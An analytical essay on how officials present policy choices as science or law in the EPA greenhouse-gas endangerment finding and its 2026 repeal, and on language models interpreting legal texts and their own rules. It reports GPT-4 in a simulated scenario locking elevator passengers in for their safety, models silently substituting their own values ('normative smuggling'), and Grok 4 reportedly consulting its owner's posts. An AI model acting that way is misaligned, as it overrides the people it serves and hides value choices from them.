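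The Court rejected both of the EPA's arguments, by five votes to four, in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). The Act defines an air pollutant as an "air pollution agent", including any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air, and the majority read this to cover "all airborne compounds of whatever stripe". The EPA's policy reasons did not justify "declining to form a scientific judgment", because they had nothing to do with whether the gases contribute to dangerous pollution, which is the judgment the statute calls for. The agency could put off a decision if the science was too uncertain to support one. The Court left open whether the EPA had to find endangerment.

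Justice Scalia argued in dissent that neither the statute's text nor precedent supported the majority in accepting only scientific uncertainty as a reason for the agency to defer judgment. Whether or not he was right, the ruling limited the reasons that later officials could openly give. An Administrator who thinks that regulating greenhouse gases would cost too much can't use that as a reason for refusing to make the judgment, but may reach the same result by disputing the science or denying that the statute covers the problem. Officials setting the ozone standard face a similar temptation because they may not weigh costs.

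### Evidence and judgment in 2009

Bush's EPA responded in 2008 by asking for public comments, and warned that regulation could bring "an unprecedented expansion of EPA authority". EPA issued the finding in December 2009, under President Obama. In EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2009), Administrator Lisa Jackson defined the air pollution as the combined mix of six long-lived gases in the atmosphere. She discussed the science and the law under separate headings. For the science, she relied mainly on large reviews by the United Nations climate panel, the U.S. government's climate research program and the National Research Council.

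Jackson described her own judgment as a sliding scale. A catastrophic harm could count as a danger even if it was unlikely, and a milder one could count if it was likely. For example, she thought even a low probability of more destructive hurricanes was enough to find coastal communities in danger. This resembles the rule for the town's water filter, except that Jackson considered the harm of missing a real danger but not the cost of regulation. She read the Act as leaving that cost for a later step, when the EPA would set the standards. Without it, the rule gives no threshold, so she had to set one using her own judgment.

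Climate science could not settle some of Jackson's other choices either. She left out planned adaptation, such as sea walls that would reduce the damage from rising seas. Commenters objected that this made her assessment hypothetical, because people will certainly adapt. She answered that the statute required her to assess the risk if nobody acts to reduce it. She also had to decide whether American vehicles, which produced 4.3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, "contribute" to the problem. She decided that they do, partly on grounds of fairness and cooperation, because no country or industry would ever be responsible for a global problem if small shares didn't count.

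The EPA nevertheless maintained that the Supreme Court had allowed it to consider only science. Calling the decision scientific is less misleading here than it was for ozone, where choosing a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion left a lot of room for value judgments. A yes-or-no finding leaves much less if the evidence passes any threshold a reasonable person might set, as it arguably did for flooding and sea level rise. The 4.3 percent share and the treatment of adaptation were more open to dispute. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding, deferring to the EPA's assessment of the evidence.

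### The scientific ground disappears

In July 2025 Administrator Lee Zeldin proposed to repeal the finding, along with every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles that the EPA had based on it. His main grounds were legal. As an alternative ground, he proposed to find that the scientific record did not support the original finding, partly because its predictions had been too pessimistic. This alternative drew on a report that five critics of mainstream climate projections had written for the Energy Department.

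The proposal received about 572,000 comments, the largest share of which concerned the scientific alternative. During the comment period, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report concluding that the evidence for the 2009 finding had grown stronger.

In the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the EPA dropped the scientific alternative and said it had not relied on the Energy Department report. Zeldin still had "concerns" about the 2009 science, but the agency considered it "unnecessary and inappropriate" to resolve them. When some commenters complained that the proposal had ignored the National Academies' work, the EPA replied that its authority was "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis".

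| | Presented as fact | Presented as law | Presented as policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 finding | Greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, and vehicles contribute | The Act covers these gases, and only science counts in the finding | Costs and other policy concerns, left for the later step of setting standards |
| 2025 proposal | As an alternative ground, the 2009 predictions were too pessimistic | "Air pollution" means local or regional pollution | As another alternative, the standards do more harm than good by making new cars expensive |
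| 2026 rule | Vehicle standards would barely affect global temperature | The Act gives no power to regulate vehicles over climate change | The response to climate change, left to Congress |

The repeal covers only the finding about vehicles, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*. The EPA said it would deal separately with rules under other parts of the Act.

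### The legal arguments and the answers to them

The EPA's central argument is that "air pollution" in section 202 means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. Greenhouse gases spread around the globe and cause harm indirectly. The agency relies on the words' ordinary meaning when Congress enacted them and on its own practice. Between 1965 and 2009, officials issued at least fifteen rules under the section on pollutants such as carbon monoxide and soot, but none on climate change. Opponents of the 2009 finding had also pointed out that Congress wrote separate provisions for some international problems, including damage to the ozone layer.

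This reading is hard to reconcile with *Massachusetts*. The Court sent the matter back to the EPA to judge whether greenhouse gases endanger health or welfare, which would have been pointless if the section did not cover them. The EPA answers that the Court interpreted only the term "air pollutant". It adds that in 2014, in a case about permits for factories and power plants, the Court held that a substance can meet the Act's general definition of a pollutant without falling under every program in the Act. That is a fair reading of the 2014 decision, but in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011) the Court had said that *Massachusetts* made plain that carbon dioxide emissions "qualify as air pollution subject to regulation under the Act".

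Another difficulty for the EPA is that the statute's definition of effects on welfare lists "weather" and "climate". The agency can reply that the list describes what air pollution may affect and does not define air pollution. Congress might also have been thinking of local effects, such as haze that cools a valley. Still, the list makes it harder to argue that Congress thought of air pollution only as something people breathe.

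The EPA also relies on the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power plants in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of vast economic and political significance. The EPA argues that the national response to climate change is such a question, and that the power to set emission standards for cars does not clearly cover it. Defenders of the 2009 finding can answer that section 202 assigns exactly that task, setting emission standards for cars, to the agency. The EPA itself wrote as late as 2024 that it had clear authorization. Under *Massachusetts*, the agency could not cite costs as a policy reason for refusing to judge, but under the major questions doctrine large costs can serve as evidence that Congress did not mean to give it the decision.

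The EPA also makes a narrower argument about procedure. Jackson issued the finding first and the standards later, reasoning that the Act was silent about the order. The EPA now reads the Act as requiring an agency to make the finding and set the standards together, and points out that after *Loper Bright* it can't treat silence as a source of power. It also objects that Jackson assessed the danger from global emissions and then asked separately whether American vehicles add to them. Jackson had relied on a 1976 decision about leaded gasoline, in which the appeals court let the EPA consider the lead in people's bodies from all sources. If a court accepted only the timing objection, a later EPA could meet it by issuing the finding and the standards in one document.

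Finally, the agency argues that the standards are futile. It calculated that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from every vehicle in the United States would lower the global temperature in 2100 by about 0.037°C and the sea level by 1.4 centimeters. It assumed that the actual standards would achieve about half as much. It notes that measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the reduction it calculated for ending all vehicle emissions.

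Climate modelers can check the figure of 0.037°C. But the comparison with past variation only shows that the effect would be hard to detect in the temperature record, and an undetectable change in the average can still add to the damage from floods and heat. Whether so small a reduction is worth having depends on its cost and on how much people value preventing the harm. The EPA thinks trillions of dollars is far too much to pay for it, and many people would agree. This is a value judgment based on a technical estimate, but the EPA includes it among its legal grounds, which it says rest partly on "legal conclusions drawn from modeling". Jackson rejected a similar argument in 2009 because the section concerns whether pollution is dangerous and never mentions how effective the standards would be.

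### What each label gains in court

When the EPA dropped the scientific alternative, it gave up the deference that courts show to findings of fact but not to readings of law. It also avoided the difficult task of defending a new scientific finding against the National Academies and a mass of technical comments. In the final rule, the agency treated those comments as outside the scope of its decision.

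A legal victory would also last longer than a scientific finding. If Zeldin had found the science too uncertain, the next Administrator could have cited newer studies and made the opposite finding. But if the Supreme Court adopted the EPA's reading of "air pollution" as the best one, no later administration could regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles under section 202 unless Congress changed the law or the Court overruled its decision. Under *Chevron*, the next administration could often have switched to another permissible reading.

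Only a court can make the reading permanent in this way. The agency's own interpretation lasts only until the agency changes it, and if the agency lost in the Supreme Court, the opposite reading could become just as permanent. A ruling on the timing argument alone would leave the main question open.

The pace of the litigation therefore matters. Challengers first filed in the federal appeals court in Washington on February 18, 2026 (Menton, 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main briefs. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, fears that a new administration could take office in 2029 and reverse course before the Supreme Court rules. Environmental and public health groups filed a separate suit in June over the procedures the EPA had followed (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal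 process*).

On July 29, about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the appeals court to pause the case for 30 days. In their motion, which Menton quotes in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), they dispute the futility argument. They complain that the EPA first relied on the Energy Department group's work and then substituted a new analysis whose methods and data it had not previously disclosed. This complaint, which Menton considers trivial, concerns the part of the repeal that depends on a technical calculation, and outsiders can't check a calculation properly without its data and methods. As of mid-August, the court had not scheduled the main briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website that opposes most climate regulation.

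### Policy presented as law

The EPA maintains that it lacks the power, and that the statute controls "regardless of policy preferences". Its critics believe that this reading serves a policy the administration had already chosen. They can point out that President Trump ordered a review of the finding's legality on his first day back in office, in an executive order called "Unleashing American Energy". The proposal then offered half a dozen arguments for repeal, and the agency still repealed the finding after abandoning several of them. That pattern is suggestive but weak evidence, since lawyers routinely offer alternative arguments for the same result.

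The EPA also noted that voters in 2024 had chosen a candidate who promised a change in climate policy, and it called the election "an independent and sufficient basis for reassessing and revising legal interpretations". An election is a good reason to look at a statute again, but it can't change the best reading of words that Congress enacted decades earlier. If the EPA relies on the election to help justify its new reading, it is treating the question at least partly as one of policy.

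The EPA faced much the same accusation in 2009. President Obama had announced a plan for new vehicle standards in May, seven months before the finding, and opponents concluded that the outcome was already certain. The EPA replied that he had only supported the start of a public process. Presidents of both parties appoint officials who share their aims, and a reading that officials adopt for political reasons may still be the best one, so a political motive is no reason to reject either decision.

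Officials can thus present a policy choice as a legal conclusion, but this works differently from the science charade. Judges need no training in climate science to test the EPA's reading of "air pollution", because they have the same text, history and precedents as the agency. They are more likely to be misled when these sources support two readings about equally and the agency insists that only one is possible. The officials have then made a choice, attributed it to Congress and avoided having to defend it. Zeldin never had to say whether greenhouse gases endanger Americans, or how much harm would be acceptable in return for cheaper cars.

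Internal memos and drafts would be the most direct evidence of which account is right, because they could show whether the EPA's lawyers seriously considered readings that would have preserved the finding, and whether anyone told them what to conclude. Without them, outsiders can check whether the agency follows its legal principles when they lead to results it dislikes. For example, if a standard is unreasonable because its effect on a global problem is tiny, the agency should apply the same test to rules the administration favors.

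The EPA maintains that Section 209 of the Act, which bars most state emission standards for new vehicles, still applies. This looks convenient, because an administration that opposes greenhouse gas rules would want to end its own power to issue them while keeping the ban on the states. But the position also has a basis in the text, since the ban refers to "emissions" and doesn't depend on a finding about air pollution.

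In 2020, during President Trump's first term, the EPA weakened the greenhouse gas standards for cars but issued the new ones under section 202, which it could do only if it had the power it now denies. The agency explains its change of position by citing later Supreme Court decisions. *West Virginia* does strengthen the major questions argument. But the argument that "air pollution" means local or regional pollution rests mainly on wording, history and practice that were already available in 2020. The main legal obstacle to that argument then was the appeals court's 2012 ruling, which still stands.

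## Language models asked what a law or a rule means

Both sides of the greenhouse gas dispute argue about "air pollution" from the statute's wording, its history and earlier court decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, tried another kind of evidence by asking chatbots what some disputed words meant. Chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text from enormous collections of it. Newsom thought chatbots' answers might reflect how people ordinarily use a word because the models are trained on so much writing.

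### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell, a contractor, sank a trampoline into a family's backyard, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap. A child got hurt and the family sued him. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping", but the insurer refused to pay. The dispute reached the Eleventh Circuit (2024), the appeals court on which Newsom sits, as *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*

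Newsom began with dictionaries, which didn't settle the matter. Requiring landscaping to be natural would exclude a walkway, and requiring it to improve an area's looks would exclude regrading a yard to keep a basement dry. Newsom had once regraded his own yard and thought of it as landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline made him doubt that it qualified, but he couldn't say why. A clerk then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. It answered that landscaping changes the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard answered that it depended on how broadly one defined the word and that there was "no right or wrong answer".

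The chatbots had no effect on the result. The court ruled for the insurer because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not install recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the application part of the policy. Newsom described his experiment in a separate opinion.

Judge Newsom consulted language models again a few months later, in the Eleventh Circuit case *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who "physically restrained" someone, and appeals courts disagree about whether pointing a gun and ordering people not to move is enough. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each. The wording varied, but the answers consistently described bodily contact or a physical object such as handcuffs. Newsom also thought that a threat alone was not physical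 restraint, but he voted to uphold the longer sentence because earlier decisions of his court had held that it was.

### From a mass of text to the meaning of a word

American judges often try to read a legal text as an ordinary speaker of English would. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested at a hearing that the best way to find out how ordinary people would read it would be to poll 100 of them. Judges can't do that in every case, and only a few editors write each dictionary they might consult instead. One of the models behind ChatGPT learned from more than 400 billion words, which Newsom believed ranged from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. On this argument, a model that can predict which words people will use in context has learned how they use "landscaping".

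Newsom proposed chatbots as one aid alongside dictionaries but listed several drawbacks. Models sometimes invent facts. Their training text underrepresents people who write little online. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described a sled and left out the knitted cap that the word also means in parts of the South. Lawyers might try different questions until they got the answer they wanted, though he thought disclosing all the questions would help. And the law gives words the meaning they had when the text was adopted, which may have been in 1868. He also concluded that judges should ask chatbots what a word means in general, not whether it covers the facts of the case.

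All this amounts to a claim of expertise about usage. It belongs to the technical component, because researchers can check it by asking people.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prompting from the bench* that a model trained on countless uses of a word can't necessarily survey those uses and report what they have in common. More likely, it imitates what people have written about words in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums. The trampoline case is consistent with this explanation. Snell's lawyers had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT's definition began with altering "the visible features of an area of land", and Bard's was even closer to Wikipedia's. Newsom may have received a paraphrase of a source he already had.

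Newsom took the small variations among the 30 answers he collected as a good sign, because he expected ordinary people's answers to vary a little around a common core too. But ten answers from one model, unlike answers from ten people, show only how consistent that model is, and its answers may not match the range of opinion among English speakers.

### 138 insurance claims, nine ways

Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 short stories about insurance claims. They asked 15 models, from the small and old GPT-2 to GPT-4, whether ordinary speakers would consider the person in each story covered. In one story, a minor accident damages the GPS device in a driver's car, and the policy covers "car accessories". An earlier study had collected about 30 answers to each story from a group of more than 1,300 American native speakers of English.

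They asked about each story in nine ways. Some changes were trivial, such as "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Others reversed the question ("is John not covered?") or asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. The content stayed the same, so a model that understood the policy should have reached the same conclusion each time.

Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question for at least 127 of the 138 stories. All nine wordings produced the same conclusion in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and story. When the researchers asked the large model Llama-70B to agree that the person was *not* covered instead of covered, the share of stories it classified as covered changed by 44 percentage points.

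The figure of nine in 2,070 understates how consistent the best model was. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 stories. Some of the wordings would also confuse people, for example "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered". Still, a lawyer needs only one wording that produces a favorable answer. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items.

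The researchers then compared the models with people. For each story, they took the difference between the probabilities a model gave to "covered" and "not covered", and checked how well it predicted the share of people who had answered "covered". This difference predicted best for GPT-4 with the plain question, where it accounted for 60 percent of the variation in human answers. The researchers could get GPT-4 to match the majority 83 percent of the time by using the human answers to choose the cutoff. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time.

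GPT-4's judgments sometimes differed widely from people's. In one story, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The insurance policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people did.

Eric Martínez tested GPT-4 on words from real court cases. It agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of them, and on 83 percent of those where the majority was clear. He concluded that models can track public opinion about meaning at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to rely on a source that is wrong about one time in six and gives no reliable sign of when. Martínez has a point, because judges' intuitions and dictionaries are sometimes wrong too. But judges have to give reasons, and a higher court can correct their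 mistakes about ordinary usage.

### Steadier answers from newer models

Most of the 15 models had little training beyond text prediction and following instructions. Newer systems "reason" by generating a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In a 2026 follow-up, Dawson Petersen and two of the same researchers tested GPT-5 on similar stories. According to a summary by Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording, but its answers still didn't track people's closely enough.

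The complaint about wording may be going out of date while the complaint about accuracy remains. A remark in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) suggests that the two are connected. The paper estimates how ambiguous a rule is by having a model imitate many different people and measuring how far their verdicts differ. It uses a model without reasoning, partly because reasoning "tends to collapse" the spread of answers. If so, a reasoning model may give a steady answer to a question on which people are divided, which makes its answer look like better evidence of how people use words than it is.

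*Silicon Formalism* (2026) found the same steadiness in a test of legal decisions. GPT-5 played a federal judge who had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages for a car accident. The court had to apply a fixed rule in some versions and a flexible standard in others. Under both, the location of the accident completely determined GPT-5's decision, regardless of how sympathetic the parties were. Human judges in an earlier experiment were less uniform. Under the fixed rule, sympathy appeared to shift their decisions by 36 percentage points, although that could have been chance. Most people would want a judge to ignore sympathy when applying a fixed rule, but perfect uniformity is less clearly a strength under a flexible standard, which is meant to leave room for judgment.

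Researchers also have difficulty telling why a model's answers change. *Judge AI* (2026) tried several sets of instructions on GPT in a simulated court case, but could not establish for certain whether the changes came from the content of the instructions or from the model's randomness.

Newer models may do better where a text has a definite answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested them on construction insurance rules with exceptions to exceptions. GPT-5.4 got all 11 cases right and GPT-5.3 got seven. This is weak evidence, because with 11 cases GPT-5.3's true accuracy could be anywhere from 35 to 85 percent. An earlier version of the paper also gave its score as three because of a fault in the testing software. Following a chain of exceptions is also a different skill from knowing whether people would call leaking paint an escape of water.

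### An elevator under Asimov's laws

AI developers also write rules for the models themselves, which the models have to interpret as they work. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, to let them come to harm. Earlier passengers have mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. A couple who seem unaware of this get in and insist on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the elevator for their own safety. When the researchers added that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there now risked doing more harm than good. GPT-4 was applying the same law both times, but it first treated infection as the harm that mattered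 and later gave more weight to confinement.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a list of such rules in 2023 and called it a constitution. It wrote them for a training method in which a model criticizes and revises answers using a randomly chosen rule, and a model also judges which of two answers follows a rule better. Those judgments shape the finished system's behavior, so if the judging model reads "harm" narrowly in one case and broadly in the next, the system is trained on that inconsistency.

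He and colleagues took 56 rules from that list and had five openly available models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent.

To measure disagreement, the researchers used entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p* of the interpreters find that an answer complies, the disagreement is:

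D = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

D is 0 when the interpreters all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five interpreters, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The researchers averaged D over 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots from the WildChat collection. They also tried two remedies borrowed from the legal system.

One way to reduce disagreement was to prescribe a method of interpretation, as judges do when they follow accepted principles for reading statutes. The researchers wrote 12 methods, including one for reading a rule narrowly, by its text, and another for reading it broadly, by its purpose. They tested the methods on the five rules the five models had disagreed on most. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no prescribed method. Many methods reduced disagreement over a rule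 about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as an agency does when it turns a vague statute into a detailed regulation. Here a single model played 12 interpreters, one for each method. A second, smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement. The table shows shortened versions of the five rules they rewrote.

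| An answer must originally ... | After rewriting, it must ... | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
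| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

A value of 0.413 is about what you would get if one of the 12 dissented in every conversation. After the rule was rewritten, disagreement fell to about the level of one dissenter in every twelfth conversation.

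### Agreement on the wrong reading

These are large improvements in consistency, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent reading may not be the one the rule's author intended.

The first rule in the table shows how this can happen. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with torture. An answer about a cake recipe doesn't discourage torture, so a strict interpreter could say that it breaks the original rule. It doesn't promote torture either, so everyone can agree that it complies with the new one. That probably explains much of the improvement. But the two rules differ when the subject does come up. Suppose someone argues that torture is justified and asks for help polishing the essay. An answer that fixes the grammar and doesn't comment on the argument arguably satisfies the new rule and breaks the old one. The author may have wanted the duty to object, which the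 rewriting removed. (One passage in the paper has the two versions the wrong way around.)

To guard against such changes, the researchers had seven people compare the old and new wordings, and for these five rules most of them saw no substantial shift in meaning. One of the two rewriting methods also penalized every changed character, but that is a poor measure of changes in meaning, since adding "not" changes very few characters and reverses the rule.

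Prescribing a method has a similar problem, because the narrow and broad methods led to opposite verdicts in some conversations. In those conversations, whoever chooses the method also chooses the outcome. Without instructions, the five models leaned toward broad readings overall. A developer who prescribes the narrow method would get more agreement but, for some rules, a much less protective system. The entropy score can't show which method the developer should choose.

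### A value choice that looks like a reading

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, think He and colleagues misdiagnosed the problem. If interpreters disagree about "humanity's benefit" in 85 percent of conversations, the likely reason is that reasonable people disagree about it too. Removing the disagreement leaves the moral question unresolved and hides that someone has chosen an answer. They would worry even more if all five models had agreed from the start, because that would create the illusion of a single correct reading.

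Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a word has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate people would have had about it. They give three reasons to treat models differently from the people and institutions that also settle ambiguities all the time: one model may answer the same question for millions of users, people tend to take its answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for appealing it. They accept that models often have to choose a meaning to be useful, and object only where the choice does some harm.

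One of these harms is "normative smuggling", in which a model replaces the user's values with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral. Suppose a manager gives a model a stack of résumés and asks who is most qualified. "Qualified" could mean productive, good at leading or able to get along with the team. The manager may take the model's answer as a fact about the applicants, when the model has also decided what the company should value.

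This resembles the science charade, except that it can happen without a motive. Officials had political and legal reasons to call the 1979 ozone limit science, whereas a model has no political or legal stake in its answer. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, training rewards a single confident answer and penalizes hedging, and many users and software systems require a simple label. The closest parallel is Wagner's unintentional charade. Wagner's remedy was to change the agencies' incentives, and the equivalent for a model would be to change its training to reward pointing out that a question has several reasonable answers.

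The other main harm here is that language models can displace interpretive authority. People know when a judge has decided what a word means, and they can appeal. If a model's answer is used instead, that power moves to the company that built the model, often without anyone having chosen to transfer it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite reports that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on divisive political topics.

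They also criticize Newsom for assuming that "landscaping" has one correct meaning for a chatbot to find. This seems a fair criticism of his question about the trampoline, but less fair of his proposal as a whole. He later decided that he should have asked only for the general meaning, and he insisted that no judge should apply a chatbot's definition mechanically. Bard also gave both a broad and a narrow definition and explained what followed from each, which shows that a model needn't reduce an ambiguous word to one meaning. Newsom put this answer in an appendix and wrote that the precise details weren't particularly important. But for a judge who wanted to know how far usage could settle the case, it was probably the most useful answer he received.

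Disagreement among interpretations can also be useful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe Dave Willner's proposal for moderating online content, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each post. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who write the policy, because they have a decision to make. Another group, He and colleagues, would instead use the disagreement to find a wording that removes it.

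### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list that He and colleagues had studied with a much longer constitution that explains the company's reasons. Under the constitution, Claude should read users' instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and look for the best overall interpretation when instructions from a business using Claude are ambiguous. Where the constitution is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself". The evidence for that reading includes the text, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and its broader intentions.

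This supplies two things that the 2023 list lacked: a prescribed method of interpretation and something like a legislative history. But apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic generally prefers the model's good judgment to strict rules. It says that in the document, words like "good" and "ethical" mean whatever they normally mean. This appeals to ordinary meaning, as in the trampoline case, but ordinary speakers disagree much more about these words.

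OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, relies more on rank. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Default behaviors, which developers and users can change, come last. The model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. If a request is unclear, it should weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the trouble of asking. It should usually attempt the task and state its assumptions, but ask first if a mistake would be serious. If two of OpenAI's fixed rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing.

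A model can partly remedy normative smuggling by stating its assumptions. A manager who reads "I took 'qualified' to mean years of relevant experience" can object. This works only if the model identifies its reading as an assumption, which it won't do if it treats one meaning of "qualified" as obvious.

Both companies have the final say on what their documents mean, in that they can rewrite them and retrain the model. Neither document gives users a way to appeal a reading to an independent body. In a conversation, the model's reading takes effect first, and any correction comes later. Anthropic says its views on safety should prevail over those of others who instruct Claude because current laws and norms make it responsible for the model, and it doesn't claim any special wisdom. The Clean Air Act separates knowledge from authority in the same way.

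### Usage, intention and permission

A model's interpretation of an instruction may involve a claim about how people use the words, a claim about what its principal meant, or a claim of authority to choose a meaning where the words leave it open. An Iowa school district's use of ChatGPT, described by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, involved all three. In 2023 the district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having staff review every book.

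"Most people would say this passage depicts a sex act" is a claim about usage. The district could check it by showing the passage to a sample of readers. The insurance tests suggest that a model would often be right about the majority, but would sometimes be confidently wrong and might not show how divided people were.

A claim about intention needs different evidence, both about the legislature that wrote the words and about the district that gave the instruction. The law may define the term, and the debates may show what legislators were worried about. The district may want to remove every doubtful book to avoid trouble, or as few as the law allows. A model could get either intention wrong even with complete knowledge of English usage. In Snell's case, the decisive evidence was what he had written in his application, which no study of the word "landscaping" would have turned up. The district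 has an advantage over a court reading an old statute because it can tell the model what it wants and answer the model's questions, but it can't speak for the legislature.

Some books will still be doubtful. The Bible has passages that refer to sex acts, and usage and the known intentions of the legislature and the district may not settle whether it "depicts" them. Someone then has to choose, and the model isn't entitled to do so just because it was right about the first two claims. If the district has told the model to use its judgment in doubtful cases, the model may choose, within any limits the law sets for the district. If the district only asked which books break the law, the model should report the Bible as doubtful and explain why, so that the district can decide.

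## A medical instruction to an AI: diagnosis, law and the patient's values

The Iowa school district could have answered a model's questions about what it wanted, but a patient who writes instructions for her own care may be unconscious when someone has to follow them. Suppose a 74-year-old woman with severe pneumonia is on a ventilator. Years ago she signed an advance directive, a document that tells doctors how to treat her if she can't speak for herself. It names her daughter as her decision-maker and says "continue treatment as long as it is reasonable". The daughter gives an AI system the directive and the medical records, and asks whether treatment is still reasonable.

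To answer, the AI needs a prognosis, which is technical. It also needs to know what the directive means and what the law lets the daughter decide. And someone has to judge how much suffering a given chance of recovery is worth.

### One forecast, three patients

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI forecasts that after three more weeks of intensive care, the woman has a 20 percent chance of going home, a 30 percent chance of surviving but needing round-the-clock nursing care for the rest of her life, and a 50 percent chance of dying. If the doctors stop now, she will die comfortably within a day or two.

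To compare the options, give going home a value of 100 and a comfortable death now a value of 0. Let *v* be the value of life in nursing care, and *b* the burden of three weeks of tubes, sedation and confusion. The expected value of continuing is then:

0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × *v* − *b*

Continuing is better than stopping if the result is above zero. The table applies this to three patients with the same illness and prognosis.

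| Patient | *v* | *b* | Value of continuing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept nursing care | 40 | 10 | 20 + 12 − 10 = 22 | Continue |
| Would rather die than live in nursing care | −50 | 10 | 20 − 15 − 10 = −5 | Stop |
| Dreads intensive care | 10 | 30 | 20 + 3 − 30 = −7 | Stop |

A doctor who knows only the prognosis can't tell which recommendation is right, but the prognosis still matters. If the chance of going home were 30 percent and the chance of dying 40 percent, the totals would be 32, 5 and 3, and all three patients should continue.

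Decision analysts measure such values with a method called the standard gamble. They might ask the first patient to choose between certain nursing care and a gamble that ends either in going home or in a comfortable death. If she finds the two equally good when the gamble offers a 40 percent chance of going home, *v* is 40. For the second patient, the certain option is a comfortable death, and the gamble ends either in going home or in nursing care. If she will take the gamble only when the chance of going home is at least one in three, *v* is −50.

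Few people have answered such questions before they fall ill, and answers given in good health may change. Adding up expected values is also a choice, and someone might instead refuse any real risk of permanent dependence, however good the other outcomes were.

### How well AI handles the technical part

Much of the recent evidence about medical AI concerns diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which uses a language model to simulate a panel of doctors working on a case. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI receives all the symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

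The researchers compared it with generalist physicians on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same benchmark, describes the procedure. A physician or an AI starts with a short summary of the case. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the rest of the file and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific question. The researchers score the final diagnosis and add up what the visits and tests would have cost.

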